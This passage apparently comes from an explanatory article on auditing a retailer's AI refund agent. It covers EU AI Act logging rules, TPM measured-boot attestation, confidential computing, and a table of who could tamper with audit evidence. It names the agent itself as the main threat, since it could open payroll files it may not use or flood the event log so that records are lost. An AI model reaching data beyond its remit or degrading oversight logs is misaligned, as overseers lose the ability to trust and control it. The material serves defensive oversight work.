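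Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, and that the logs give a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. Neither Article 12 nor Article 14, which covers human oversight, requires the kernel to refuse anything. A kernel log of refusals may help with Article 12, but it does little for Article 14 unless a competent person watches it and can intervene.

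Article 26 also requires the company that uses a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (European Commission, *Article 26*). Keeping them for only six months can be too little to prove a claim about a six-month period, as the retailer's missing April records show.

The retailer's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system anyway. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes decisions about promotion and dismissal, credit scoring and access to public benefits among the high-risk uses, but not shop refunds. An agent that used the payroll files to help decide whom to promote would fall under *Annex III*.

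These duties also did not apply in the period of the claim. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amendment postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

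The details of compliant logging are also unsettled. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither of the two main logging standards was final. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that system-event logs are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody carried out. If that is right, even a perfect kernel log would leave out much of what Article 12 is meant to capture.

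### What attestation adds

The auditor has so far relied on what each node reported about itself, and someone with root could fake those reports. Measured boot makes this harder. As a machine starts, each stage computes a fingerprint of the next one before running it and adds the result to a register in a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM):

`new value = hash(old value, fingerprint)`

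Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. To check a machine, a verifier sends it a random number, and the TPM signs this number together with the register's value. A machine that started with a different kernel or boot settings can't produce the expected answer, and the random number stops it from replaying an old answer. On a rented virtual machine, the TPM is usually a virtual one that the cloud provider supplies.

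This would have caught the six nodes with the old image on the day they started, if the retailer had checked them then and kept the results. The check has to happen that early because machines deleted before November can't be attested in November.

But measured boot covers only how the machine started. The payroll rule loads later, so an administrator could start the approved kernel, pass the check and then remove the rule. NVIDIA makes the stronger claim that attesting signed policies prevents an attacker with root from tampering with the policy that the runtime enforces. That may protect the policy file, but an attacker who can remove the program that enforces the policy doesn't need to change the file. NVIDIA's other measures for this situation are more convincing because they operate outside the compromised machine. They include a separate record of the machine's network traffic and a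 proxy that keeps credentials elsewhere.

Confidential computing protects a running virtual machine from the provider's host. Processors with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX encrypt the machine's memory and sign a statement of what it contained when it started. *Cloud engineering teams must protect AI agent data in use* (Anthony, 2026) quotes a Mastercard engineer who values the technology for protecting data during processing. It would do little against the retailer's main threat, which is the agent. The agent runs inside the protected machine and can reach the same shared directory, so encryption against the host doesn't stop it from opening a file there. Confidential computing would be more useful if the retailer's customers worried that the cloud provider might alter the kernel or read the payroll data.

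### Who could still alter the evidence

| Who | What they could alter | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, without root | Nothing directly, but it could produce so many events that the log loses some | Counts of lost events |
| An administrator of a node | The rule, the test results and any event that hasn't left the node | Attestation at startup, and records from outside the node |
| An administrator of the cloud account | Permissions, logging settings and the list of machines | A log account that somebody else controls |
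| Whoever holds the signing key | The approved policy, including a version with a false date | A dated copy with an outsider |
| The cloud provider | Its own access logs and lists of machines | The provider's own audits |
| The staff who prepare the evidence | The selection the auditor receives | An auditor who runs the queries |

The last of these is the easiest to fix. An auditor with read-only access to the cloud account can list the machines, fetch the permissions and query the logs without asking the retailer for screenshots. The auditor can also choose a node without warning and watch the denial test run on it.

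The cloud provider is the hardest to check. It runs the storage and also produces the access log for the payroll bucket, and the retailer has no independent record of who read an object. The auditor will rely on the provider's own SOC 2 report, which describes how the provider runs its services in general but doesn't cover this bucket specifically. If the provider's reporting period ends in June and the retailer's ends in September, the auditor also has to find out what changed in between.
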